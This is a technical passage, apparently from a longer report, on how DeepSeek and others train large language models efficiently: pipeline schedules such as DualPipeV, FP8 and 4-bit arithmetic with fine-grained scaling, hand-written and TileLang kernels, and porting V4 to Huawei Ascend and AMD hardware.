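Each GPU then holds two small stages instead of two full-sized ones, which halves the memory for parameters. The schedule still pairs forward and backward chunks. The bubble becomes ((PP − 1)/2)(FB + B − 3W), where PP is the number of positions and the times are those of the original chunks. For 16 positions, the bubble is 15 units without communication and 30 with it, compared with 14 and 28 for DualPipe.

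This doubles the traffic between stages, which Qi and colleagues consider minor next to the exchange of tokens between experts. V3's figures support this. At two bytes per number, moving a token's vector to the next stage takes about 14 kilobytes, while sending it to its eight experts and back takes about 170 kilobytes in each of a stage's roughly four layers. Even doubled, the traffic between stages is only a few percent of the total.

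DeepSeek adopted the idea and published it as DualPipeV, according to Qi and colleagues. The group found this improvement quickly, but it had a head start. DualPipe already used the group's way of splitting the backward pass, and *Pipeline Parallelism with Controllable Memory* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) had presented a general method for building schedules seven months before V3. Some of the designs in that paper were already V-shaped. In its summary of the work, Sea AI Lab estimates that one of them, with 16 stages, would halve the 1F1B bubble and store nine sets of activations instead of 16. The episode shows that a few specialists could see from DeepSeek's diagram what its own engineers had missed, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary engineering team could have done so.

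### DualPipe in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek still uses the overlap. *DeepSeek-V4* refers to a "DualPipe 1F1B overlapping scheme", which could describe either form, so DeepSeek may have dropped the two-way feed and kept the pairing.

V4 passes four vectors per token from layer to layer, where V3 passes one, so it sends four times as much data between stages. The extra vectors come from an earlier method, Hyper-Connections, and in *mHC* (2025) DeepSeek staff added a constraint that keeps training with them stable. To hide the extra communication, they extended DualPipe at the stage boundaries. They run some of the new kernels at high priority so that these kernels don't delay the transfers, and they split up long attention computations so that urgent work can interrupt them. Each stage also keeps its own starting vectors, so it can recompute results without waiting for its neighbour. DeepSeek reports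 that the four-vector design adds 6.7% to training time.

This also makes the V-shaped schedule less worthwhile for V4 than it was for V3. The schedule doubles the traffic between stages, and the added traffic is four times as many bytes when each token has four vectors instead of one, while V4's tokens are sent to only six experts instead of eight.

### Turning the schedule into running code

The schedule is easy to share. DeepSeek's project page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *DualPipe*, gives the formulas and a small example, and lists three developers, including DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang. According to the page, users with a real model have to write their own version of the step that overlaps a forward and a backward chunk. Most of the difficulty is in that step, because it depends on how long each part of the model takes.

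Other teams have also hidden communication behind computation, sometimes by a different method. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published five months after V3, describes a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers hid communication behind the experts' gradient computation, which can be postponed, and report 95% overlap, including traffic from tensor parallelism. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes interleaving several streams of data, which cut expert traffic from 30% to 5% of all communication time. Neither figure measures the speedup of a whole training run.

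The University of Washington group measured speed and reported in June 2026 that DualPipeV processed 13% more tokens per second than 1F1B on a 1-billion-parameter model. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the gain was 10% over a variant of 1F1B that gives each GPU several smaller stages, and 6% over Nvidia's Megatron version of that variant. These gains are far below the near-doubling that the formulas allow with a 1:1 ratio, but the gain depends on how much time a run spends on communication, and the models were a small fraction of V3's size.

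The formulas leave out the traffic from adding up gradients across copies of the model, which competes with the exchange of tokens for the network. *Piper* (2026) compares running the two at once, which causes interference, with running them in turn, which delays the tokens. It can be fastest to split the gradient traffic into smaller pieces and send them between the token exchanges.

Of the three public training frameworks in the Washington comparison, only TorchTitan supported overlap of this kind. It gained 3% on the small model, while the researchers' own system gained 13% with the same published schedule. The researchers attribute the gap to threads in TorchTitan that unintentionally wait for each other when launching the forward and backward work.

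## Training in 8-bit arithmetic

DualPipe and the communication kernels keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy but don't make them faster. To speed up the arithmetic, DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit format, BF16. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and network bandwidth. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, which makes it hard to cover both the very large and the very small numbers in a neural network.

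### What fits into eight bits

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold the mantissa, which gives its digits. DeepSeek used E4M3, a format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. If e is the exponent field (0 to 15) and m the mantissa field (0 to 7), the value is

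±(1 + m/8) × 2^(e−7)

except for a few patterns reserved for zero, very small numbers and errors. Three mantissa bits give only eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by about 6%. Four exponent bits limit the range: the largest value is 448 and the smallest above zero is 1/512. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It rounds to within 0.4% and covers about the same range as the 32-bit format FP32.

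Part of the gain in speed comes from memory. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) points out that processors spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive, and that halving the bits doubles how many arrive per second. Numbers with fewer bits also need smaller circuits. The part of the adder that aligns two numbers grows with n log₂ n for n bits, or 64 units for 16 bits and 24 for 8, so a chip maker can fit more arithmetic into the same area. DeepSeek used FP8 for all three multiplications in a layer, so the H800's theoretical doubling of speed applied to all three.

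Because 8-bit numbers have a narrow range, a kernel has to rescale values before converting them. Common practice was to find the largest absolute value in a whole matrix, scale the matrix so that this value became 448, round, and undo the scaling after the matrix multiplication. A single extreme value, or outlier, can then cause small values to round to zero.

Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 1,000. The scale is 448/1,000, or 0.448, so an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.000448. That is less than half of 1/512, so it rounds to zero, as does every entry below about 0.002. Now suppose the kernel gives each group of 128 numbers its own scale, and the largest number in this entry's group is 0.01. The scale is 44,800, and 0.001 becomes 44.8. The nearest FP8 value is 44, which converts back to 0.00098, an error of about 2%. The outlier of 1,000 now reduces the accuracy of only the small numbers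 in its own group.

### One scale for every 128 numbers

V3's kernels use a separate scale for each 1 × 128 tile of activations. A tile is 128 consecutive numbers from one token's vector, so a vector of 7,168 numbers has 56 scales. The weights, which are matrices of parameters, have one scale per 128 × 128 block.

The shapes depend on the direction in which the GPU adds. In the forward pass it adds products along a token's vector, so a tile of activations has to run along the vector. To compute the gradient of a weight matrix it adds across tokens, so the tile has to run across 128 tokens, and the kernels have to regroup the activations between the two passes. A square block of weights needs no regrouping, because it keeps its shape when the backward pass transposes the matrix.

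Using square blocks for everything would have been simpler, but when DeepSeek tried them for the multiplication that passes gradients back to earlier layers, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged (its loss got out of control) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that gradients differ greatly in size from one token to the next, so a block that mixes 128 tokens contains outliers that one scale cannot handle. The engineers could not have found this problem by timing kernels, because the square-block version ran without errors and the failure appeared only when they trained a model with it.

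Scaling values in small groups also let V3 use a more precise format. Earlier FP8 methods used E4M3 in the forward pass but switched to E5M2 for gradients, giving up a mantissa bit for more range. V3 needed less range because every tile had its own scale, so it could use E4M3 throughout. The kernels also compute each group's largest value from the current data, whereas some earlier frameworks estimated it from previous steps.

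### The 14-bit accumulator

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. FP8 frameworks usually rely on the chip keeping the running total in a much more precise format, such as FP32. DeepSeek found that the H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of precision in that total.

Zhao and colleagues later described the cause. The tensor core takes 32 products at a time and shifts them to line up with the largest. It keeps 13 bits after the leading one, cuts off the rest, and adds the result to a 22-bit register that also has 13 mantissa bits. When the running total is between 512 and 1,024, the register's neighbouring values are 1/16 apart, and a product smaller than that can vanish. In FP32 they would be 1/16,384 apart. Outliers make this worse, because two FP8 numbers at the maximum of 448 have a product of about 200,000, where the register's values are 16 apart.

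The loss of precision grows with the length of the sum. In DeepSeek's test with two random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Some FP8 frameworks nevertheless used this low-precision addition by default.

DeepSeek's remedy was to interrupt the sum. After every 128 products, the kernel copies the partial total from the tensor cores to the CUDA cores, the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, which continue the addition in FP32. This also solved another problem. Tensor cores on the H800 cannot apply a different scale to each group of 128, and partial sums with different scales cannot simply be added. If P_j is the partial sum for group j, and a_j and b_j are the scales of the activation tile and the weight block, the correct entry is

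y = Σ_j P_j / (a_j b_j)

The CUDA cores can remove the scales as the partial sums arrive, so one interruption handles both accumulation and scaling.

The CUDA cores are too slow to do more than add up the partial sums. Lee and colleagues quote peak speeds on the H100 of 989 trillion BF16 operations a second for the tensor cores and 134 trillion for the CUDA cores. DeepSeek reduced the delay from moving partial sums to the CUDA cores by alternating two groups of warps. While one group transfers its partial sum, the other keeps the tensor cores multiplying. The H800's matrix instruction handles 32 products at a time, so 128 products take four instructions. In DeepSeek's experiments, 128 products was the shortest interval between transfers that improved accuracy significantly without much overhead.

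The two DeepSeek papers differ somewhat on the overhead. The V3 report calls the extra computation for removing the scales minimal. A few months later, Zhao and colleagues wrote that moving partial sums between the two kinds of core adds a "large" overhead that lowers efficiency. The doubling is therefore an upper limit on the gain from FP8.

### What stayed in higher precision

Some parts of V3 stayed in BF16 or FP32 because they are sensitive to rounding or take so little time that FP8 would save almost nothing. These were the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, expert scoring, the normalization steps that keep vectors at a standard size, and the attention operations.

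The training code also keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and converts it to FP8 for each multiplication. If the master copy were in FP8, the model would stop learning because small updates would be lost to rounding. For example, the FP8 value just below 1 is 0.9375, so a parameter lowered from 1 to 0.9999 would round back to 1 at every step. An FP32 master copy accumulates these small changes until their total is large enough to change the FP8 value.

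DeepSeek also chose a storage format for each kind of data. It stored many activations in FP8 until the backward pass needed them, which halved the memory they took up. Attention outputs were more sensitive to precision, so it stored them in a custom 12-bit format.

DeepSeek also tried a logarithmic format to shrink the experts' results, which travel back in BF16. Small dense models trained more accurately with the 8-bit version than with either FP8 format, and the 10-bit version was about as good as BF16. But Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H800, computes logarithms and exponentials too slowly. Converting the numbers inside the communication kernels could add 50% to 100% in overhead, so DeepSeek dropped the format.

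### Does FP8 make the model worse?

DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 by training two mixture-of-experts models in each format, one with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion parameters on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well inside the normal variation between training runs.

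This is good evidence, but V3 was nearly three times the size of the larger test model and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as either test model. Nobody trained a BF16 copy of V3, so we don't know whether a small gap opened later in the run.

The tests also used a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues put the operations per token of DeepSeek-V2, which is about the same size as the larger test model, at 62% of V3's. V3's pre-training used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, the larger FP8 run would have taken about 100,000 GPU-hours and the matching BF16 run up to twice that. Together they would amount to roughly a tenth of V3's official training, and DeepSeek's published cost excludes such experiments.

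Lee and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud studied whether FP8 training saves time overall. Each step may be faster, but a run that diverges wastes the time since its last saved copy, and a model that needs more steps or more tuning can use up the time saved. They ran three kinds of experiment, all on dense models much smaller than V3.

They first compared BF16 with a more precise format, TF32, on a small GPT-2 model, stopping each run after 5% of the usual training. Of 188 BF16 runs that differed only in their random starting point, 18 diverged, while none of the 70 TF32 runs did. So BF16, the baseline in most FP8 studies including DeepSeek's, is not perfectly stable either.

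They then tested MS-AMP, a public FP8 package older than V3. A 120-million-parameter model trained on carefully filtered web text did as well in FP8 as in BF16. A GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset did worse in FP8, and the gap remained after six times as many steps. The gap widened when the final layer, which produces the predictions, also ran in FP8. DeepSeek kept that layer in higher precision.

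In their third experiment, Lee and colleagues imitated formats between 16 and 8 bits by deleting bits from ordinary numbers. Removing one exponent bit from BF16 stopped the model from learning. Removing mantissa bits made training gradually less stable. A 7-billion-parameter model diverged within 5,000 steps with three or four mantissa bits. With five, its loss looked normal, but a measure of how sharply the loss rises after small changes to the model's outputs was already three times its BF16 value. The researchers regard this as an early warning of divergence.

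The imitation introduced larger errors than V3's arithmetic, which may explain why this result seems to contradict DeepSeek's even though E4M3 also has three mantissa bits. Deleting bits always makes a number smaller, by up to about 11%, while rounding to the nearest value errs in both directions by at most about 6%. Lee and colleagues also shortened the result of every multiplication, whereas V3's kernels produce results in BF16 or FP32.

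The study does not test DeepSeek's method, and its stated conclusion covers only the methods then available. Lee and colleagues cite V3 in support, arguing that DeepSeek would not have needed custom kernels if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. The finest scaling in the earlier work they reviewed was one factor per row, and none of it used groups as small as 128. Nvidia's training library had supported FP8 for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open-source model had been trained with FP8 before V3.

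Their warning about late failures also applies to DeepSeek's tests. They cite a study by Fishman and colleagues in which 7-billion-parameter models in FP8 began to diverge only after 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek's comparisons ran at least four times as long, which is one reason to trust them more than most such comparisons.

### Fine-grained scaling built into the chip

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for more precise accumulation and for tensor cores that handle group scales themselves. They cited Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, as an example of hardware with such cores. Nvidia had announced this feature before V3 came out, and the underlying idea, called microscaling, dates from 2023 at the latest. DeepSeek's kernels therefore gave Hopper a feature that Blackwell would have as standard.

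*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, describes how Blackwell does the arithmetic. The tensor core reads a block of 16 or 32 numbers together with the block's scale. It adds up the products within the block, applies the scales, and accumulates the partial sums in higher precision until it has an FP32 result.

| | V3's kernels on the H800 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that share a scale | 128 activations, or a 128 × 128 block of weights | 16 or 32 |
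| Where the scales come off | CUDA cores | Tensor cores |
| Where the exact addition happens | CUDA cores, after every 128 products | Tensor cores |

On Blackwell, a programmer no longer has to move partial sums between two kinds of core or time two groups of warps so that neither waits. Those two tasks were the parts of V3's FP8 method that most needed an expert kernel writer. The scientific part had become public knowledge, and Nvidia followed the method in DeepSeek's report when it needed an FP8 model as a baseline for its 4-bit experiments.

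Labs that still train on H800s or H100s need the software version, and DeepSeek has published its kernels in a library called DeepGEMM. Labs that use the hardware feature still have to make some decisions themselves, such as which layers to keep in higher precision, and these decisions became harder when labs moved to four bits.

### Pre-training in four bits

Blackwell multiplies 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, depending on the version of the chip. Before scaling, a number in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can only be zero or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has a second scale, in FP32.

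In the earlier example, the entry of 0.001 shared a scale with a maximum of 0.01. NVFP4 would scale the maximum to 6 and the entry to 0.6, which rounds to 0.5. Undoing the scaling gives 0.00083, an error of 17% instead of 2%. Any entry smaller than 1/24 of the largest number in its block becomes zero.

Nvidia's recipe adds four measures to keep training stable:

- About 15% of the layers that multiply by weights stay in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. With every such layer in four bits, training diverged.
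- A random Hadamard transform spreads outliers before one of the two gradient multiplications. The kernel multiplies both matrices by the same special matrix, and the two changes cancel in the product. If a group of 16 numbers contains one 16 and fifteen zeros, the transform turns it into sixteen numbers of plus or minus 4, which suit a shared scale much better.
- Each 16 × 16 block of weights has one scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Otherwise the backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one that produced the loss.
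- Gradients use stochastic rounding. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.5 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, so the average stays at 0.6 and errors do not build up in one direction.

Nvidia used these measures to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% worse for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% worse at the end. Scores on most benchmarks were about equal, such as 62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The 4-bit model was almost three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects is due to noise in the tests. The paper is about accuracy and does not report how much faster the training ran.

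The layers kept in BF16 reduce the speedup from NVFP4. The faster version of Blackwell multiplies NVFP4 numbers six times as fast as BF16 and three times as fast as FP8. If 15% of the multiplication stays in BF16, the other 85% takes about 14% of the time the whole job would take in BF16, so the total falls to 29%. That is 3.4 times as fast as using BF16 throughout, but only 1.7 times as fast as using FP8 throughout. On the slower version, the speedup over FP8 shrinks from 2 times to about 1.4. Keeping the sensitive layers in FP8 instead of BF16 would recover part of the lost speed.

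In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat tested several later improvements to the recipe on the same software and hardware. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion on up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best combination had a final loss less than 1.2% higher than BF16 on the dense model and less than 0.81% higher on the mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia's 2025 recipe was a further 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points behind, respectively. DeepSeek's bound for FP8 was 0.25%, so 4-bit training still loses several times as much quality by this measure.

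Agrusa and colleagues dropped the earlier recipe's square blocks of weights. They instead scaled weights in rows of 16 and rounded them again for the backward pass, which lowered the loss. The largest gain came mainly from replacing stochastic rounding with a method that is also unbiased but makes smaller errors.

Even the best combination needed high-precision layers. With every layer in four bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. A closely related recipe had worked without high-precision layers, but on smaller models and shorter runs. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A lab that tests 4-bit methods with short runs can detect those that fail outright but may still choose the wrong one.

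As chips have taken over more of the arithmetic, the remaining work in low-precision training has shifted towards running long experiments on how models learn, which is closer to a research scientist's job than a kernel writer's. Some kernel writing is still needed, because the transforms add matrix multiplications that need efficient kernels.

### Four-bit weights in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has used four bits more cautiously. *DeepSeek-V4* introduces them only in post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a lab teaches the model to follow instructions and reason. The aim is to make the model cheaper to run. Rounding a finished model's parameters to four bits makes it less accurate, so DeepSeek uses quantization-aware training, which trains the model with the rounded parameters so that it learns to compensate.

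For the experts' weights, each step works as follows:

1. The code rounds the FP32 master copy to a 4-bit format with one scale for every 32 numbers.
2. It converts the result to FP8 without further loss. FP8's two extra exponent bits can absorb the differences between the small groups' scales, provided that the scales within a 128 × 128 block do not differ too much. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet this condition.
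3. The existing FP8 kernels do the multiplications.
4. The gradients go directly to the master copy, as if no rounding had taken place.

This let DeepSeek add 4-bit training without changing its FP8 framework. When the model generates answers during reinforcement learning, it uses real 4-bit weights, which take less memory, load faster, and make the model behave as it will for customers.

Low-precision addition is a problem between GPUs as well as inside them. When copies of V4 combine the gradients of their experts, the code sends the gradients in BF16 with stochastic rounding, which halves the traffic. The usual methods add gradients in stages as they pass between GPUs, and each low-precision addition would introduce an error. In V4's code, each GPU instead receives one part of the gradients directly from every copy and adds the values in FP32.

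Outliers also still occur. V4's loss spikes came from extreme values in its mixture-of-experts layers, and one of DeepSeek's two remedies was to limit certain values in those layers' SwiGLU function to between −10 and 10. Fishman and colleagues had already identified SwiGLU as a source of huge activations in FP8 training. DeepSeek reports that both remedies keep training stable, but it has no full theoretical explanation of why they work.

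V4's 4-bit weights save memory, but they don't yet speed up arithmetic. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, and estimates that future hardware could make the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficient.

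## Hand-tuned compute kernels, kernel languages and other chips

Besides multiplying matrices in 8 bits, a GPU in a training step runs kernels that normalize vectors, compute attention, apply activation functions and convert numbers between formats. Standard software would have split the architecture of *DeepSeek-V4* into hundreds of small operations. DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with larger kernels of their own.

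### What a kernel writer decides

A GPU's main memory is slow compared with its arithmetic units. Each SM also has a small, fast store called shared memory, and its threads keep a few numbers in registers, which are faster still. A kernel writer decides how to divide the data, which SM works on each piece, and when each piece moves between kinds of memory.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TileLang*, use the multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, A and B, as an example. Their kernel works as follows:

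1. It cuts the result into 64 tiles of 128 × 128 numbers and gives each tile to one block of threads, which runs on one SM.
2. The block copies a 128 × 32 piece of A and a 32 × 128 piece of B into shared memory.
3. The tensor cores multiply the two pieces, and the threads add the products to running totals in their registers.
4. Meanwhile, the block fetches the next two pieces. After 32 rounds the tile is complete, and the block writes it to main memory.

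Each round loads 8,192 numbers and uses them in 524,288 multiplications, or 64 per number. A kernel that fetched both factors from main memory for every multiplication would move 128 times as much data.

The tile size is a compromise. On an H800, 64 tiles keep 64 SMs busy and leave the other 68 idle. Cutting each tile in half occupies 128 SMs, but then each loaded number is used in only about 43 multiplications. The better choice depends on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits the kernel. The programmer also has to consider how numbers are laid out in shared memory, which consists of banks that each serve one request at a time. Threads reading from the same bank have to wait, and changing the order in which the numbers are stored can avoid this.

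A fused kernel saves further trips to memory by doing several operations in one pass. V4's experts use a function called SwiGLU, whose inputs DeepSeek limited to prevent loss spikes. The function splits a vector into halves a and b, caps a at 10, keeps b between −10 and 10, and computes a × σ(a) × b, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Ordinary PyTorch code runs this as a chain of kernels, each of which loads its input from main memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the result back for the next. A fused kernel loads a and b once, keeps the intermediate values on the chip and writes only the final result.

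Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured the difference for *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that trained V4 further on Huawei chips. The chain used six kernels per call and took 1,652 microseconds, while their fused kernel computed the same formula in 186 microseconds.

### DeepGEMM, FlashMLA and identical results

DeepSeek published two libraries of its own kernels in February 2025. DeepGEMM does general matrix multiplication (GEMM) with V3's 8-bit method. FlashMLA computes V3's form of attention. DeepSeek wrote FlashMLA for serving finished models, where requests vary widely in length, so it makes inference cheaper but accounts for none of the savings in V3's pre-training.

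By V4, DeepGEMM also contained the fused expert kernel and had replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication library, because cuBLAS could not guarantee bit-identical results.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Fast kernels often divide a long sum among SMs differently depending on how much other work there is, so the same token can produce slightly different outputs in different batches.

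DeepSeek wanted to guarantee batch invariance, meaning a token's output is the same to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch, and determinism, meaning that repeating a training step gives exactly the same numbers. Being able to replay a run exactly helps engineers find hardware faults and software bugs, and lets researchers trace a loss spike to the calculation that caused it. Identical arithmetic also keeps pre-training, post-training and inference consistent with one another.

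Batch invariance is hard to combine with speed in attention. When a model generates text, a standard method called split-KV spreads the work for one sequence over several SMs so that they all finish at about the same time. DeepSeek could not use it, because splitting the work changes the order of addition. Without it, each sequence stays on one SM. If a GPU with 132 SMs receives 140 sequences of equal length, it processes 132 together and then the last eight, while 124 SMs stand idle. The last eight take as long as the first 132. DeepSeek's solution uses two kernels:

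- The first handles the full rounds and computes each sequence inside a single SM.
- The second handles the leftover sequences and spreads each one over several SMs, which read directly from one another's shared memory. The engineers designed it to add numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure.

Matrix multiplication has a similar shortcut, split-k, which cuts each long sum of products into parts and adds the parts at the end. DeepSeek stopped using split-k in most cases and tuned its own kernels until they matched or beat it in most of the important cases.

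In training, the main obstacle to determinism is the backward pass, where many SMs may add to the same number in memory in no fixed order. For V4's sparse attention, the engineers gave each SM its own buffer and then summed the buffers in a fixed order. For the experts, they fixed the order of the tokens on each GPU and kept data from different GPUs in separate buffers.

This work can save GPU-hours by shortening the search for faults, but it doesn't speed up a run that has no faults. It also shows that a lab can need kernel writers even when a fast standard library exists.

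### TileLang

DeepSeek's engineers developed V4's fused kernels with TileLang, a language that Wang and colleagues created at Peking University with co-authors from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research. Programmers write TileLang in Python. The matrix multiplication above takes about twenty lines, in which the programmer chooses the tile sizes, reserves shared memory and registers, and writes the loop that copies and multiplies. The compiler turns this into CUDA code, assigns the work to threads and makes them wait for one another where necessary. It also overlaps copying with multiplication in loops that the programmer marks for this.

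Wang and colleagues designed TileLang to improve on Triton, an older language that hides threads and memory layout from the programmer. They argue that this makes Triton easy to use but frustrates experts, for example when they multiply matrices of low-precision weights, as DeepSeek does. TileLang lets a programmer override the compiler and set a memory layout or a thread's task by hand.

DeepSeek reports that TileLang delivered "optimal performance with minimal effort". It also let the developers prototype new variants of attention quickly and keep optimizing the same code afterwards. A research scientist who can test an idea at reasonable speed in TileLang depends less on CUDA specialists. But DeepSeek does not say how many people or hours the kernels took, so "minimal effort" is hard to compare with the effort of writing CUDA.

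### How much skill moves into the compiler

According to *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (2026), the programmer in a tile language specifies the tiles, the movement of data, the parallel division of work and the layout, and the compiler decides how the hardware carries them out. Much of the expert work is therefore in the software beneath the program. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether two kernels compute the same result, and reports using it on matrix multiplications generated by TileLang. The fast versions relied on templates from CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of tuned building blocks, so a TileLang user benefits from the library without having to know how it works.

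DeepSeek had to improve the TileLang compiler. Before each kernel starts, the CPU checks that the inputs have the right shape and format. These checks ran in Python and took tens or hundreds of microseconds, which could be longer than a short kernel took to run. The engineers cut this to less than a microsecond by making TileLang generate faster code for the checks. They also connected the compiler to Z3, a theorem prover, so that it could verify facts about array positions and apply optimizations that would otherwise be unsafe. And they matched TileLang's arithmetic rules to those of Nvidia's compiler, so that a TileLang kernel could reproduce the results of a hand-written CUDA kernel bit for bit. That comparison still requires someone to write the CUDA kernel. The fused expert kernel that DeepSeek released is also in CUDA.

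In *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 common AI operations in two simpler tile languages, Triton and Nvidia's cuTile, and ran them on a B200. After automatic tuning of settings such as tile size, the Triton kernels were on average 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch and the cuTile kernels 1.58 times as fast. PyTorch was at least as fast as Triton on nine operations and at least as fast as cuTile on twelve. The tuned kernels were still well short of what the hardware allows, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the compiler and memory behaviour often matter more than the settings a programmer can change.

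Cui and colleagues excluded TileLang because it exposes more low-level controls. Their results suggest that good kernels have become easier to write, but that the best possible kernel still takes someone who understands the chip and the compiler. One compiler team can serve many kernel writers, so a lab that uses TileLang probably needs fewer specialists than one that writes everything in CUDA. Because TileLang is open source, some of those specialists don't need to work at the lab.

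Faster kernels sometimes require changes to the model. In V4, four kernels handled the extra vectors that each token carries from layer to layer. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek changed how the model mixes those vectors so that a single kernel could handle them in one pass. This halved that part of the model's memory traffic during inference. A compiler could not have made this change, because it must preserve the calculation it receives.

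### Training on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other work, and the programmer controls how data moves into the chip's buffers. CUDA kernels do not run on the 910C. Kernel writers can use AscendC, Huawei's own language, which has much less public code to learn from than CUDA.

Press reports in 2025 claimed that DeepSeek had tried and failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips. The reports relied on unnamed sources and gave no measurements, so they are weak evidence about what went wrong. DeepSeek also tested the fused expert kernel on Ascend, but its published speedups for that kernel are for inference.

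*SLAI T-Rex* provides much better evidence about training. The Shenzhen team trained DeepSeek's finished V4 models further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. This is post-training, but it uses full forward and backward passes and updates all the parameters. One run of the smaller model completed 800 steps on 128 chips without numerical failures. That is a much easier test of reliability than pre-training, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

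The team also recorded one training step of the larger V4 model and counted 206,503 kernel launches. Excluding communication, their running times add up to 39.84 seconds, which is not the length of the step. Communication took up slightly more than half of the total kernel time.

The bottlenecks in computation were a handful of large kernels specific to V4 and a long series of small kernels that PyTorch had generated from simple formulas. Among the large ones, the backward kernel for sparse attention alone took 17% of the computing time. It kept the arithmetic units busy for less than a tenth of its run because it spent most of its time moving data and calculating addresses. Among the small ones, an operation that only converts numbers between formats ran 40,063 times.

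The engineers used an AI system to tune the large kernels, which made the sparse-attention kernel up to 1.24 times as fast. For the chains of small kernels, they identified the formula each chain computed and rewrote the chain in AscendC as one or a few kernels. They also rewrote some slow Triton kernels. The table gives their combined results for the forward and backward passes.

| Part of the model | Computing time before | After | Speedup |
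|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing each token's four vectors | 4.91 s | 2.07 s | 2.4 times |
| SwiGLU in the experts | 2.29 s | 0.41 s | 5.5 times |
| Encoding each token's position | 3.02 s | 1.06 s | 2.8 times |

The rewrites saved 6.7 of the 39.84 seconds spent on computation, about a sixth. Communication took at least as long as computation, so they cut total kernel time by less than a tenth. Over the whole project, the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful model computation nearly tripled, from 11.67% with the public recipe to 34.22%. Kernel work on this scale cannot account for most of that increase. The team also changed how it split the model among chips, overlapped communication with computation, and moved the optimizer's data to CPU memory between updates.

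One of its scheduling decisions shows why a technique may not transfer to another cluster. The engineers rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that overlaps the exchange of tokens between experts with computation, because that exchange took only 14.5% of communication time on their cluster, which has fast links between chips. Most of the rest went on combining partial results and gradients and on passing data between pipeline stages. They also argued that DualPipeV would roughly double the memory needed for parameters. DualPipeV actually removes that drawback of the original DualPipe, but the argument about communication would be enough by itself.

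Triton runs on Ascend as well as on GPUs, so the same project tested how well a kernel language carries over to another chip. Its Triton kernels produced correct results but made poor use of the chip's local memory. Rewriting a normalization kernel in AscendC made it about 7.5 times as fast in each direction, mostly because the new version processed several rows at a time on each core. Finding out what a kernel is waiting for and keeping its data on the chip works on both kinds of hardware, but the engineers had to know how the Ascend buffers and instructions work to do it there.

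### Running V4 on AMD chips

The AMD port involved only inference. In the single-author paper *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) describes getting the smaller V4 model to run on four MI250 accelerators, each with two 64-gigabyte GPUs. He started from SGLang, a public model-serving system, and AMD's kernel libraries, and wrote his own kernels where those were too slow or did not work.

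An early version generated about 60 tokens a second, but its results were wrong. One of AMD's older kernels returned zeros on this chip. Huang replaced it, but the output of a later multiplication was still badly wrong. He traced this to a kernel that expected its weights in a different order. Within each group of 128 columns, it returned eight blocks in the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. Reordering the weights once, when the model loads, fixed the problem. The corrected system ran at only 14 to 15 tokens a second.

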